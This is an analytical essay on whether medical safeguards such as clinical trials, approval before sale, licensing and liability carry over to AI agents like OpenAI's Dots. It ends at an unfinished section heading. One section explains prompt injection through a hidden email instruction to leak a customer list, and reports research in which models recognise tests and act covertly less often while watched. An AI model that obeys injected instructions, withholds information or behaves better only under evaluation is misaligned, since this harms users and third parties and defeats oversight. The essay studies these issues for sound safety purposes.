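# Why medical safeguards only partly carry over to AI agents

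## Medical safeguards, AI agents and the conditions a safeguard needs

A safeguard is a rule, procedure or institution that exists to prevent, detect or repair harm. The main safeguards in medicine are clinical trials, approval before sale, the licensing of practitioners, informed consent, outcome registries and liability for harm. They developed at different times and now apply to a treatment one after another. Writers on AI ethics have looked to medicine as a model for years, and the comparison matters more now that people give AI systems access to their inboxes and payment cards. Whether a medical safeguard would protect anyone in that setting depends on how it works and what conditions it needs.

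### One hip replacement

Before selling a new artificial hip, a manufacturer runs clinical trials. Doctors fit the new implant in some patients and an established one in others, then compare the groups on an outcome chosen in advance, such as how many patients need a second operation within ten years. A regulator reads the results and can refuse to let the company sell the implant.

The surgeon who fits it holds a licence, which a medical board grants after long training and can take away. Before the operation, the surgeon explains the risks and alternatives so that the woman can give or refuse informed consent. Afterwards, the hospital reports the operation to a registry, which records everyone who received a treatment and what happened to them later. If a type of joint tends to loosen early, the pattern shows up across thousands of patients, even if each surgeon has seen only one or two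 failures. And if the woman comes to harm because the surgeon was careless or the joint was defective, liability law lets her claim compensation.

Real cases are less tidy. Regulators let some implants onto the market without a fresh trial, and not every country keeps a registry.

### What AI agents do in late 2026

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as sending email or changing files, over many steps without a person approving each one. A chatbot's text usually causes harm only when somebody acts on it, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can cause harm directly.

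Staufer and colleagues' survey of 30 widely used agents uses four criteria to make the definition more exact. An agent must make consequential decisions without continuous input from its user. It must pursue a high-level goal by breaking it into parts, which in practice means making at least three tool calls on its own from an instruction that does not spell out the steps. It must have write access to a computer, so that it can change things outside the conversation. It must also handle vague instructions and new tasks. They use verbs such as "choose" and "pursue" as shorthand for computation, without claiming human-like intention, and ordinary talk of an agent "deciding" something is best taken the same way.

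A manager at a small company asks an office agent to organise an open day for customers. The agent reads old email to find out who came last year, edits the guest spreadsheet, orders the catering on the company's account and publishes an announcement on the website. The manager is the user because she gives the agent its task. The company is the operator because it set the agent up, gave it tools and runs it, though with many products the user does this too. The developer is the firm that trained and released the underlying model. Third parties are everyone else the agent's actions affect, here the caterer, the guests and perhaps a former employee named in the announcement. The agent is general-purpose, meaning that people can use it for tasks nobody listed in advance, such as organising this open day.

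Such agents are in ordinary use. OpenAI launched its version, Dots, on 29 September 2026, and its *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". At first only subscribers paying $100 a month could use them. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 2 December the company opened them to its $20 plan and to users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. A dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts its user connects. It has its own computer and keeps working between conversations. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* suggests having it turn an interview transcript into show notes and social media posts, which comes close to the office agent's whole job.

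The user chooses what a dot may do on its own. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists actions, including sending an email, deleting a file and making a purchase, that may need extra review because they affect another service, expose sensitive information or are hard to undo. Users can also watch, stop or redirect background work, and a payment feature for American subscribers completes purchases only with the user's approval (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Most of these controls belong to the user, and the caterer and the former employee have no way to stop a dot themselves.

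Outsiders also know little about how developers test such products. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 agents that were on the market at the end of 2025. They found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Most did not, by default, tell third parties that they were dealing with an AI, so a caterer might never learn that software had placed an order.

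An agent also acts as both product and practitioner, roles that are separate in a hip replacement. The implant is a product, made in thousands of near-identical copies, and it makes no choices once it is in the patient. The surgeon is the practitioner, who looks at the particular patient and decides what to do next. The office agent is ready-made like the implant but chooses its own steps like the surgeon. Trials and approval developed around products, and licensing around practitioners, so neither kind of safeguard was designed for something that is both. The agent also keeps changing. In November, Forlini reports, OpenAI began routing different Dots tasks to different underlying models, and it released two new models in the same month.

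### Testing whether a safeguard carries over

Four questions show what a safeguard depends on: what goes into it, what it does with that input, which precondition it needs in order to work, and whether that precondition holds for AI agents. A precondition is a feature of the setting without which the safeguard does not work.

The swab count in surgery is a simple example of how the questions work. Nurses count the swabs before the surgeon starts and again before the surgeon closes the wound. If the counts differ, the team looks for a swab inside the patient. The check works only if somebody knows the right number in advance.

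The surgical count carries over if the office agent's task is to sort a folder without deleting anything. A simple program can compare the files before and after, and this check works as well as the count does in the operating theatre.

Suppose instead that the manager tells the agent to invite "the usual people". Nobody has written down how many invitations should go out, so a count of 140 sent messages can't show whether the agent sent too many or too few. The safeguard would carry over if the company established the expected number by having the agent submit a guest list for approval before it sends anything.

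There are also tasks with no correct total. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists, among everyday uses, helping to build a website for a small business and then continuing to look for leads as the business grows. No particular number of messages is correct for that task, so the count does not carry over.

Those are the three possible verdicts. As the example suggests, one safeguard can earn different verdicts for different uses of the same agent. The six medical safeguards need rather more than a number:

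| Safeguard | What goes in | What it does | Precondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | Comparable groups of patients who receive different treatments | Separates the effect of the treatment from chance and from differences between patients | An outcome that researchers can define in advance |
| Approval before sale | Evidence from tests | Keeps a product off the market until a regulator accepts the evidence | A stated use, and a product that stays the same between test and sale |
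| Licensing | Training, examinations and a record of conduct | Keeps unqualified or dangerous people out of practice | A practitioner whom a board can examine and sanction |
| Informed consent | An explanation of risks and alternatives | Lets the person who will bear the risk refuse it | An identifiable person to ask before the act |
| Outcome registry | Reports of every treatment and its later results | Reveals harms that no single clinic could see | A count of all uses as well as of the harms |
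| Liability | A claim by the injured person | Pays for harm and gives others a reason to take care | Someone whom a court can hold responsible |

### Mittelstadt's four differences

Before products like Dots existed, Mittelstadt (2019) gave reasons, in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, to doubt that ethical principles would influence AI developers as they had influenced doctors. By then, at least 84 initiatives had published AI principles, and many had converged on principles close to the four used in medical ethics. An expert group of the European Commission, for example, proposed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Mittelstadt argued that such principles have influenced medicine because medicine has four features that AI development lacks.

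One condition is a common aim, backed by fiduciary duties. A fiduciary must put another person's interests ahead of their own, as a trustee must when managing a child's inheritance. Doctors disagree about what health is and how to promote it, but they owe this duty to their patients. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient whose interests come first, and companies owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders. Mittelstadt anticipates the objection that hospitals also have budgets and that private firms develop many new therapies. He calls the resemblance superficial, because strict regulation keeps hospitals from sacrificing patients to profit. This is a good answer, but it makes the argument depend on regulation, which a legislature could also create for AI. Mittelstadt accepts that a framework establishing fiduciary duties for AI would change his conclusion.

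Medicine also has a shared professional history, much of it marked by failure. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the atrocities of Nazi doctors. The American research rules of the 1970s followed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no such past. Mittelstadt adds that they would find it hard to acquire one, because a surgeon often sees the result of a decision quickly, whereas developers may never learn how their design choices affected anyone, and when something does go wrong, people can rarely trace it to a single team member or action.

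His third difference concerns methods for turning principles into practice. Medicine has ethics committees, professional boards, accreditation schemes and precedents to help practitioners apply "do no harm" at the bedside, and generations of practitioners have tested and revised them. AI developers have methods for bringing values into design, but researchers have studied them mostly in universities, without release deadlines. Words such as "fairness" have several defensible meanings that call for different products, and each developer picks one because no institution settles which applies.

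The last is legal and professional accountability. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice and lose the right to practise. The two big computing associations, the IEEE and the ACM, can expel a member. But an expelled member can still write software, since most countries don't require a licence for that work.

Mittelstadt wrote about the people who build AI and the principles they sign, so his argument may only partly apply to agents. His examples of AI in use were systems for criminal sentencing and insurance, where the person at risk is usually not the customer. An office agent does serve its user, who partly fills the role of the patient. But designing a product to help its user is not the same as having a legal duty to put that user first, and third parties are in the same position as in 2019. His four differences also affect the six safeguards unevenly. They matter most for licensing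 and liability, which work on people and firms. They matter less for a trial, which needs a measurable outcome, or a registry, which needs a complete count. Both could in principle work in an occupation with no shared ethics.

Later papers draw opposite lessons from the comparison with medicine. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) largely accepts Mittelstadt's list and adds that, because software work is not a regulated profession in several countries, a body that writes standards has nobody "on whom" to impose them. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) instead recommends medicine as the template for an AI developers' professional code, arguing that AI may affect society at least as much as medicine does. High stakes are a reason to want a safeguard, but they don't show that a copied one will work. The paper's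 history of medical codes supports its case better. British and American doctors drafted their first codes in the nineteenth century and have been revising them ever since, so medicine had to develop into a profession suited to such rules.

### Conditions that people can build, and safeguards that fail at home

That history suggests that a precondition missing today could still be built. Mittelstadt proposes licensing developers of high-risk AI, starting with systems such as facial recognition for the police, although he thought stronger accountability unlikely in the near term. Some preconditions for agents would take much less work than creating a new profession. For example, a developer could make an agent identify itself to the caterer by changing a default. Other preconditions require giving up something customers want. An operator can make an agent easier to test by listing every task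 it is permitted to do, but the agent then loses the generality that many people bought it for. "Carries over if someone builds the precondition" can therefore mean anything from changing a setting to passing a law, so the verdict should state what the precondition would require and what would be lost.

It is also a mistake to compare agents with an idealised clinic. Mittelstadt concedes that medicine's standards have not entirely prevented negligence and that its principles have not been "an unqualified success". The Tuskegee doctors belonged to a profession with a written code dating from 1847. A safeguard that looks weak for agents may also have been weak for patients, and a safeguard can meet all its preconditions and still achieve little. Codes of ethics are the clearest case in Mittelstadt's evidence. He cites a meta-analysis, covering occupations in general, which found that merely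 having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. An effect appeared only where organisations made the code part of their culture and actively enforced it. AI companies could quickly adopt a medical-style code, but on that evidence it would change very little until someone had the power to punish breaches.

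## Clinical trials and the need for a defined outcome

A clinical trial relies less on professional culture than a code of ethics does, because its result depends on what happens to patients. A manufacturer's sincere belief in its new hip implant counts for little if more of the patients who received it need a second operation.

### How researchers design a trial

Designing a trial starts with the indication, which is the condition and patients a treatment is approved for or, at this stage, those its manufacturer hopes to get it approved for. For the implant, this might be severe arthritis of the hip in adults. The researchers then decide which of those patients are eligible. They might exclude people with an infected hip, who would have more complications whichever implant they received. Narrow criteria make a result easier to interpret, but doctors can't be sure it holds for the people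 left out.

The trial also needs a comparison group, here the patients who receive the established implant. The researchers assign the implants at random, so that age, weight and general health differ between the groups only by chance. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a comparison made without random assignment. About 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona could practise maths on a website with an AI tutor. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in the year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all, roughly the difference between the 50th and 54th percentiles. But keen pupils may both practise more and do better in tests, so nobody can tell how much of the gap the website caused.

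A trial's endpoint is the outcome, fixed in advance, by which researchers judge the treatment. For a new implant, it could be a second operation within ten years. Trials produce dozens of measurements, and researchers who could pick one afterwards would probably find one that made the treatment look good. If the new implant is no better than the old one, on average one of every twenty unrelated measurements will still look significant at the usual 5% level.

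Last, the researchers work out how many patients they need. Suppose 2% of patients have a serious complication with the established implant, and the manufacturer hopes to show that the new one cuts this to 1%. The researchers accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (the power). A standard formula gives the number of patients in each group:

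n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the old complication rate and p₂ the new one. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With rates of 0.02 and 0.01, the square bracket comes to 0.0196 + 0.0099 = 0.0295. Dividing by 0.01² gives 295, and multiplying by 2.8² gives about 2,300 patients per group.

The rarer the harm, the more patients a trial needs to show that it has been halved. Showing a fall from 20% to 10% takes about 200 patients per group, while showing a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% takes about 23,500.

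### The same steps for an office agent

An office agent has no single intended use comparable to a drug's indication, the condition the drug is meant to treat. The agent at the small company might organise an open day on Monday and chase unpaid invoices on Tuesday. A researcher can still test the agent on one job, such as ordering catering, but the result will apply only to that job.

Eligibility poses a similar problem. Hospitals know roughly who needs a new hip, but nobody has a list of the tasks that users will bring to an agent. The company's old email could supply a sample of last year's work, but it would miss any tasks the manager attempts only because she now has an agent.

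The researcher also has to choose what to compare the agent with. It could be the manager doing the work herself, a human assistant, last month's version of the agent, or no open day at all, and each comparison could give a different answer. Agents are easier to compare than implants in one way. A researcher can copy the company's files and mailbox into a sealed test environment and give two agents exactly the same task, while a surgeon can't fit two implants in the same hip. But the copy has no real guests, so the test can't show whether people would have come to the open day or complained.

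Choosing the endpoint is the hardest step. Sorting a folder without deleting anything has an obvious endpoint, but organising an open day doesn't. The manager may care most about attendance, the caterer about prompt payment, and the former employee about keeping their name off the website. A researcher could combine several harms into one endpoint, such as any wrong payment, lost file or disclosure of private information. This would cover the listed harms, but the worst harm from a general-purpose agent may be one that nobody thought to include.

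Getting a large enough sample seems easier. Running an agent 2,300 times costs far less than operating on 2,300 people, and nobody has to wait ten years. But the calculation covers only one type of task. Making the same comparison separately for 30 types would take almost 140,000 runs. With 30 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 79%. The researcher would therefore have to demand stronger evidence from each comparison, which takes still more runs.

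### What 3,000 clean runs show

Developers may have no comparison group and report only that an agent completed many test runs without a failure. Statisticians can judge such a record with a shortcut called the rule of three. Suppose the agent fails with unknown probability p on each run, independently of the others. The chance of n clean runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, n runs would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

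If an agent completes 3,000 runs of one task without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate for that task is about 1 in 1,000. If the developer spreads the same 3,000 runs over 30 types of task, each type gets 100 runs, and the upper bound for each rises to about 3 in 100. A hundred runs without a failure give weak protection, because an agent that published a private file in 2% of its website updates would still have a 13% chance of completing 100 updates without doing so.

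If the test tasks are a random sample of what users will ask for, 3,000 runs still bound the average failure rate at 1 in 1,000. But a task that makes up one request in 1,000 could fail every time, and a random sample of 3,000 requests would miss it about 5% of the time. If the developer chose the test tasks by hand, the runs provide no evidence about the tasks left out.

### Benchmarks and the drugs that steadied the heart

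Researchers often can't wait for the outcome that matters, so they measure a surrogate endpoint that stands in for it, as blood pressure does for strokes. Surrogates save time but can be badly misleading. In the best-known medical case, heart attack survivors who had extra heartbeats starting in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, were more likely to die suddenly. Certain drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it was reasonable to expect that they would also save lives.

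The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs reduced deaths. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how the researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%), and the researchers randomly assigned these patients to continue on a drug or take a placebo. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already done well on the surrogate outcome, suppression of the extra beats. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial.

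Journal Watch reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. A summary of the final results in the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* adds that fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and other nonfatal problems were equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching patients for warning signs would have had little to notice.

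For an office agent, the usual surrogate is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers compare models with benchmarks because they are quick and cheap to run. A high score is evidence that an agent can do the tasks in the set, but it does not establish whether the company will run better or the caterer will receive the right order.

Sometimes the surrogate and the outcome move in opposite directions, as in CAST. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse in exams without it. Anyone judging by practice scores alone would have recommended unrestricted access. A version limited to tutor-style guidance avoided the harm.

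A trial of programming tools found a similar gap, though its results are now out of date. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced programmers already working on large public software projects. The programmers listed 246 real jobs, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. The endpoint was the time each job took. Because the programmers defined every job before the coin flip, AI could not improve the result merely by producing more code, as it could in several earlier studies.

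Benchmark results at the time were impressive, and the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had saved 20%, but jobs took 19% longer when they could use it. Becker and colleagues suggest that benchmarks can mislead because their tasks tend to be self-contained, need little background knowledge and have automatic scoring that misses much of what matters in real work. The programmers also misjudged jobs they had done themselves, so asking users whether an agent helps does not make up for a bad benchmark.

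Models are much better now, and a study of 16 people using tools from early 2025 isn't enough for a manager to decide whether to buy an agent in late 2026. The study is relevant here because of its method.

Doctors rely on blood pressure as a surrogate for stroke risk because researchers measured both blood pressure and strokes in many trials and found that lowering blood pressure reduced strokes. To justify relying on benchmarks in the same way, researchers would need many trials that record both an agent's score and its results in use. Such studies are scarce even in medicine, where trials are routine. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies of AI agents for medical tasks and found that most used benchmarks, simulations, old patient records or small panels of experts.

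### Attackers, and models that recognise a test

The rule of three applies only if the failure rate is fixed, and attackers can change it. An office agent reads email from strangers, and a stranger can hide an instruction in a message, for example to forward the customer list to another address (an attack known as prompt injection). Suppose an agent resists all 3,000 such messages in a test, which suggests a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. An attacker can keep rewording the instruction until one version works, then send that version to thousands of companies. The agent's failure rate on incoming attacks would then be far higher, even though the agent had not changed.

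In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), adapting their attacks to each defence. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A useful trial of an agent's security therefore has to include skilled people trying to break it, and the trial's result goes out of date as attackers learn.

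Trials of AI models are also difficult because a model, unlike a hip implant, may be able to detect that it is being tested. It works from text, and an invented company name or a suspiciously tidy inbox may give the test away. Patients can also tell that they are in a trial, which is one reason researchers often hide from them which treatment they are getting.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) looked for covert actions by AI models, such as withholding relevant information from a user. The models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation was probably a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness itself changed behaviour, with covert actions becoming rarer when awareness increased and more common when it decreased. This bias is dangerous, since an agent will look safer in tests than it is in use. More runs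 don't correct it, because if a model recognises all 3,000 as tests, they bound its failure rate only in tests.

Hospitals have a partial remedy called silent deployment, in which software works on live cases but nobody acts on its output. Fan and colleagues put this in the highest of their five levels of clinical validation, alongside prospective studies and clinical trials. A company could similarly connect an agent to its real mailbox and block everything the agent tries to send. The agent would then read genuine emails, with no invented names to reveal the test. But if it tried to order from a caterer, the caterer would never receive the order, and the test would stall at the first step that needs a reply.

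### Four trials of AI tutors

Trials are much more practical when the job is narrow. An AI tutor can run on the same kind of general-purpose model as an office agent, but it has one job, and schools already measure the result. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 nevertheless had very different results.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone of Guided Learning, a tutoring feature in the Gemini app. Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the practice website Khan Academy, in remedial maths sessions in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reports a test at the University of Maryland of a study assistant built on the model GPT-4o. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) describes a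 larger trial that followed in November, using tools that instructors had designed for their own classes.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison group | Endpoint | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms, eight weeks of lessons | Ordinary maths lessons | Maths test from an outside firm | +0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | Remedial pupils in 18 schools, two years | Usual remedial teaching, including other software | District maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year |
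| Liu and colleagues, Maryland | 2,379 students of 30 instructors, one semester | Same or similar courses without the assistant | Final course grade | −0.37 between sections of the same course, −0.29 overall |
| Li and colleagues, 19 universities | 7,200 students in 55 classes, three semesters | Classes that introduced their tools a term later | Supervised exams | +0.26 to +0.32 |

Much of the difference between the first three probably comes from how people used the tutors. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned lessons around Gemini, had pupils work with it in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. About 69% of pupils reached the 12 hours of use that Google had asked for. Pupils who were already good at maths gained most, although the product is meant to help those who are behind.

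In Tennessee almost every pupil tried Khanmigo, but few kept using it. The median pupil sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy without AI, but that comparison comes from other research. Their trial randomised the whole package and had no group that used the website without the tutor, so it can't isolate what the AI contributed.

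The Maryland result is harder to explain. Bartanen (2026), in a critique titled *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever opened the assistant. If those students accounted for the whole loss, their grades would have had to fall by about two standard deviations or more, enough to take an average student into the bottom 3%. Bartanen reasonably finds that implausible. Perhaps the assistant's presence changed how instructors taught, or how students worked even if they never opened it. Recorded participation in online course activities did fall by 0.90 standard deviations. Chance may also explain part of the difference, since only 30 instructors were assigned, and the estimate for all courses is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

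The endpoints may also matter. An outside firm hired by Google scored the maths tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Instructors in Maryland knew whether their class had the assistant, and course grades often reflect participation as well as knowledge.

Li and colleagues think their result differs from Maryland's because instructors designed the tools for their own students. This is plausible but incomplete, since Maryland's instructors could also choose the course materials and switch the assistant to a tutoring mode, though Bartanen quotes the Maryland paper's finding that only two ended the term in that mode. The larger trial's main analysis left out two classes whose instructors never properly introduced their tools, in one case because the tool's answers weren't accurate enough. A university deciding whether to copy the scheme would want such failures counted, but an analysis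 that included both classes gave similar results.

Li and colleagues found that exam results improved, but they detected no change in students' engagement or satisfaction with the course. A university that used surveys or activity records as a surrogate would have concluded that the tools had no effect.

These trials kept their endpoint fixed but did not need a fixed product. Google updated Gemini from version 2.5 Pro to 3.0 Pro with about three weeks of the trial left, and chose to let classrooms use whichever version was current. The instructors working with Li and colleagues created 33 types of AI activity, from simulated business negotiations to exam practice. The result therefore applies to a whole programme, and Li and colleagues say that they can't tell which of the 33 types worked.

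Another way to deal with changing models is to keep adding them to a running trial. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigns students from all subjects to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring, and measures their progress on material from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. New AI tutors join as developers release them, and each combination of model and reasoning setting counts as a separate tutor. So far AI and human tutoring have produced equivalent gains. Like a benchmark, the trial gives researchers a ranking they can keep up to date, but it measures how much real students learn, which is the outcome people care about.

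An office agent could go through a similar trial. A firm with 200 branches could introduce the agent in a random half of them and compare errors in customer orders between the two halves after three months. The firm would learn whether giving staff an agent reduces those errors, even if every branch uses it differently. To protect third parties, it would also have to ask suppliers and customers about harms that its own records don't show. 200 branches would be far too few to reveal a rare disaster. Clinical trials therefore carry over to agents when the outcome is narrow and fairly common, but they can't establish that an agent is safe for whatever anyone may ask of it.

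### Keeping a group that works without AI

Even a well-chosen endpoint is no use if nobody will join the comparison group. METR, a research organisation, had this problem when it tried to repeat its 2025 programming trial with newer tools. The second trial started in August 2025 and included 57 programmers and more than 800 jobs (METR, 2026). Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some jobs for fear of being randomly assigned to do them without AI. One said they avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

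The jobs with the most to gain from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have put some people off. Among the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, jobs now took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Among new recruits, jobs took 4% less time, and the interval again included zero. METR believes that AI was speeding programmers up by early 2026 and that the true effect is probably larger than these figures, but it calls its data only very weak evidence of the size of the effect.

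Time per job had been a sensible endpoint when a person did one thing at a time, but agents also made it harder to measure. Programmers would start an agent on a job and turn to something else while it worked, which left them unsure how many hours to record. Some said they now attempted different kinds of jobs, or finished the same job to a different standard.

To get around this problem, METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and fixed tasks that participants can't choose. The design that Li and colleagues used may suit offices better. Their comparison classes had to wait only one term, after which every instructor in that group introduced the planned tools. People may accept a delay more readily than a ban. But a trial with a delay of a few months can detect only harms that appear within that time, and as agents become common in offices, fewer workplaces will be able to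 wait.

### AI devices that hospitals use without outcome trials

It would be unfair to hold agents to a standard that regulators don't apply to medical products. Lunde (2026) examined all 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34, or 2.5%, had links to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start instead of searching old records. Twelve had posted results. Researchers had assessed only three devices on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

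These figures don't show that the other devices are harmful or useless. Accuracy may be a reasonable test for some of them, such as those that measure a structure on a scan. But CAST is a reason for caution, because a device can measure something correctly and still lead doctors to treatments that don't help. Lunde blames poor financial incentives, the difficulty of running trials across many hospitals, and a regulatory route that lets a manufacturer rely on a device's similarity to one already on the market.

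Most of these devices would be far easier to test in a trial than an office agent would be, because they have a stated medical use and identifiable patients, and hospitals already record deaths and readmissions. Even with all this in place, there may be no trial. A law that required outcome trials of office agents, even for a few narrow tasks, would demand more of their developers than the FDA has demanded of most companies selling AI to hospitals.

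## Approval before sale and the time it takes

A trial protects nobody if the manufacturer can ignore the result and sell the product. Legislatures therefore gave medical regulators the power to block a product from being sold. People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually want somebody to have the same power over AI models, and in 2026 the American government began to use a similar power.

### Compulsory tests and the power to refuse

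*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take a further step. That step is usually sale, but it can come earlier. For example, an American drug company needs the FDA's permission before it first tests an experimental drug on people.

Many rules require test results or restrict entry to a market, but not both. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made developers of certain powerful models report test results, but it didn't give any official the power to block a release. A city that issues a fixed number of taxi permits limits how many people can drive taxis, but the limit doesn't involve testing them.

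Testing and the regulator's veto work better together. A firm that needs a regulator's consent runs more tests than it otherwise would, because the regulator usually wants more evidence than the firm needs to convince itself. It also runs them the way the regulator prescribes. The tests give the regulator data on which to base a refusal, and they supply the warnings on the label. These tests account for most of the cost of approval.

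Carpenter and Ezell point to another incentive. Drug companies earn the most from their newest products, partly because of patents, so even a rich company needs the regulator to think well of it when it submits its next application. This incentive might work at least as well for AI developers, who also depend on their latest models and would submit another application within weeks.

### Six conditions, and an agent that several firms assemble

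Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that make approval workable for drugs and devices, then ask whether they hold for the most advanced AI models. The office agent is a harder case because several parties put it together. Suppose a developer releases a model. A software firm trains it further on business correspondence, writes standing instructions for it, and connects it to a mailbox and a payment card. The small company then gives the finished agent access to its website.

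A regulator needs a product it can identify. For a drug this is the molecule, which is the same in the trial and in the pharmacy. Carpenter and Ezell also give the example of hip implants, where a regulator can pool the experiences of thousands of patients only if they all received comparable devices. The agent has no such fixed form, because further training and the software around the model can both change its behaviour. If every set of tools counts as a new product, ten optional tools make 1,024 possible products. If only the developer's original model counts, the regulator approves it without considering the payment card. An operator could give the regulator an identifiable product by freezing one version of the model with fixed instructions and a short list of tools, but it would then have to re-test every improvement or do without it.

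The regulator also has to know which firms to regulate. Few companies can train the most advanced models, and they are well known. Far more firms adapt those models, and they often lack the expertise or access to test them properly. Drug law offers a useful approach, in which the FDA deals with a "sponsor", the firm that submits the application, even if another firm discovered the molecule. A legislature could similarly make whoever sells the finished agent responsible for testing it. That rule would cover the software firm in the example, but it would be harder to apply when the user connects the accounts herself, as with Dots.

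Carpenter and Ezell think the biggest obstacle may be the condition that harms be known and measurable. Researchers know that many drugs strain the liver, and they can detect the damage, estimate how often it happens and predict what it leads to. For AI, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some of the harms that people have listed, and other harms have not been identified. Developers try to find them through red teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to the stress tests that American authorities ran on mortgage lenders before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A regulator could measure the office agent's wrong payments, but it could not certify that the agent was free of harms no tester had thought of.

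Outsiders must also be able to see that a test took place. A drug trial is hard to hide because it involves registration, hospitals and independent statisticians, but an AI developer can run thousands of tests on its own servers and report only the flattering ones. Legislators could largely fix this by requiring developers to register tests in advance and admit inspectors, though it would take a lot of staff. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

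Even the FDA struggles to get tests done once a product is on sale. It often approves a drug on condition that the company carries out further studies. Drugs approved in 2008 came with 85 such commitments. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of them, and eight more studies were awaiting the agency's review. Companies have much less reason to finish a trial that can only bring bad news than one they must finish before they can sell the drug.

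Regulators must be able to see development as well as testing. A new medicine is hard to market secretly because insurers and pharmacies would have to cooperate. Training an advanced model is also hard to hide, since it takes a large data centre whose owner can see the computing power being used. But connecting an existing model to a payment card takes an afternoon and leaves no trace that a regulator would notice. Models can also be dangerous before anyone sells them, because a thief can copy an unreleased model and run it, whereas a failed drug usually goes unused. This is one reason to consider requiring approval before training begins.

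Developers could also move to a country with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell think international coordination would matter more for AI than for drugs, but they point to an encouraging precedent in drug regulation, where Europe used to be laxer than the United States and moved towards the stricter American standard.

The last condition is an industry and professions that support the regulator. The regulator has a manageable number of drug companies to oversee, doctors control who gets a prescription, and courts can make companies pay for injuries. A surgeon can decline to use an approved implant that she distrusts. The manager who wants help with an open day has no equivalent professional to judge the agent for her.

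Carpenter and Ezell say that none of this is an "impossibility result", because the conditions could come to hold for AI through new policies or changes in the industry, as they did for drugs. The American drug law of 1906 let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but not block them beforehand. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and proof that a drug works became compulsory only in 1962. Regulators learned as pharmacology and statistics improved. Carpenter and Ezell also acknowledge that such gradual learning could fail with AI, because some harms might be so severe that nobody gets a chance to apply the lesson.

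### The argument over an FDA for AI in 2026

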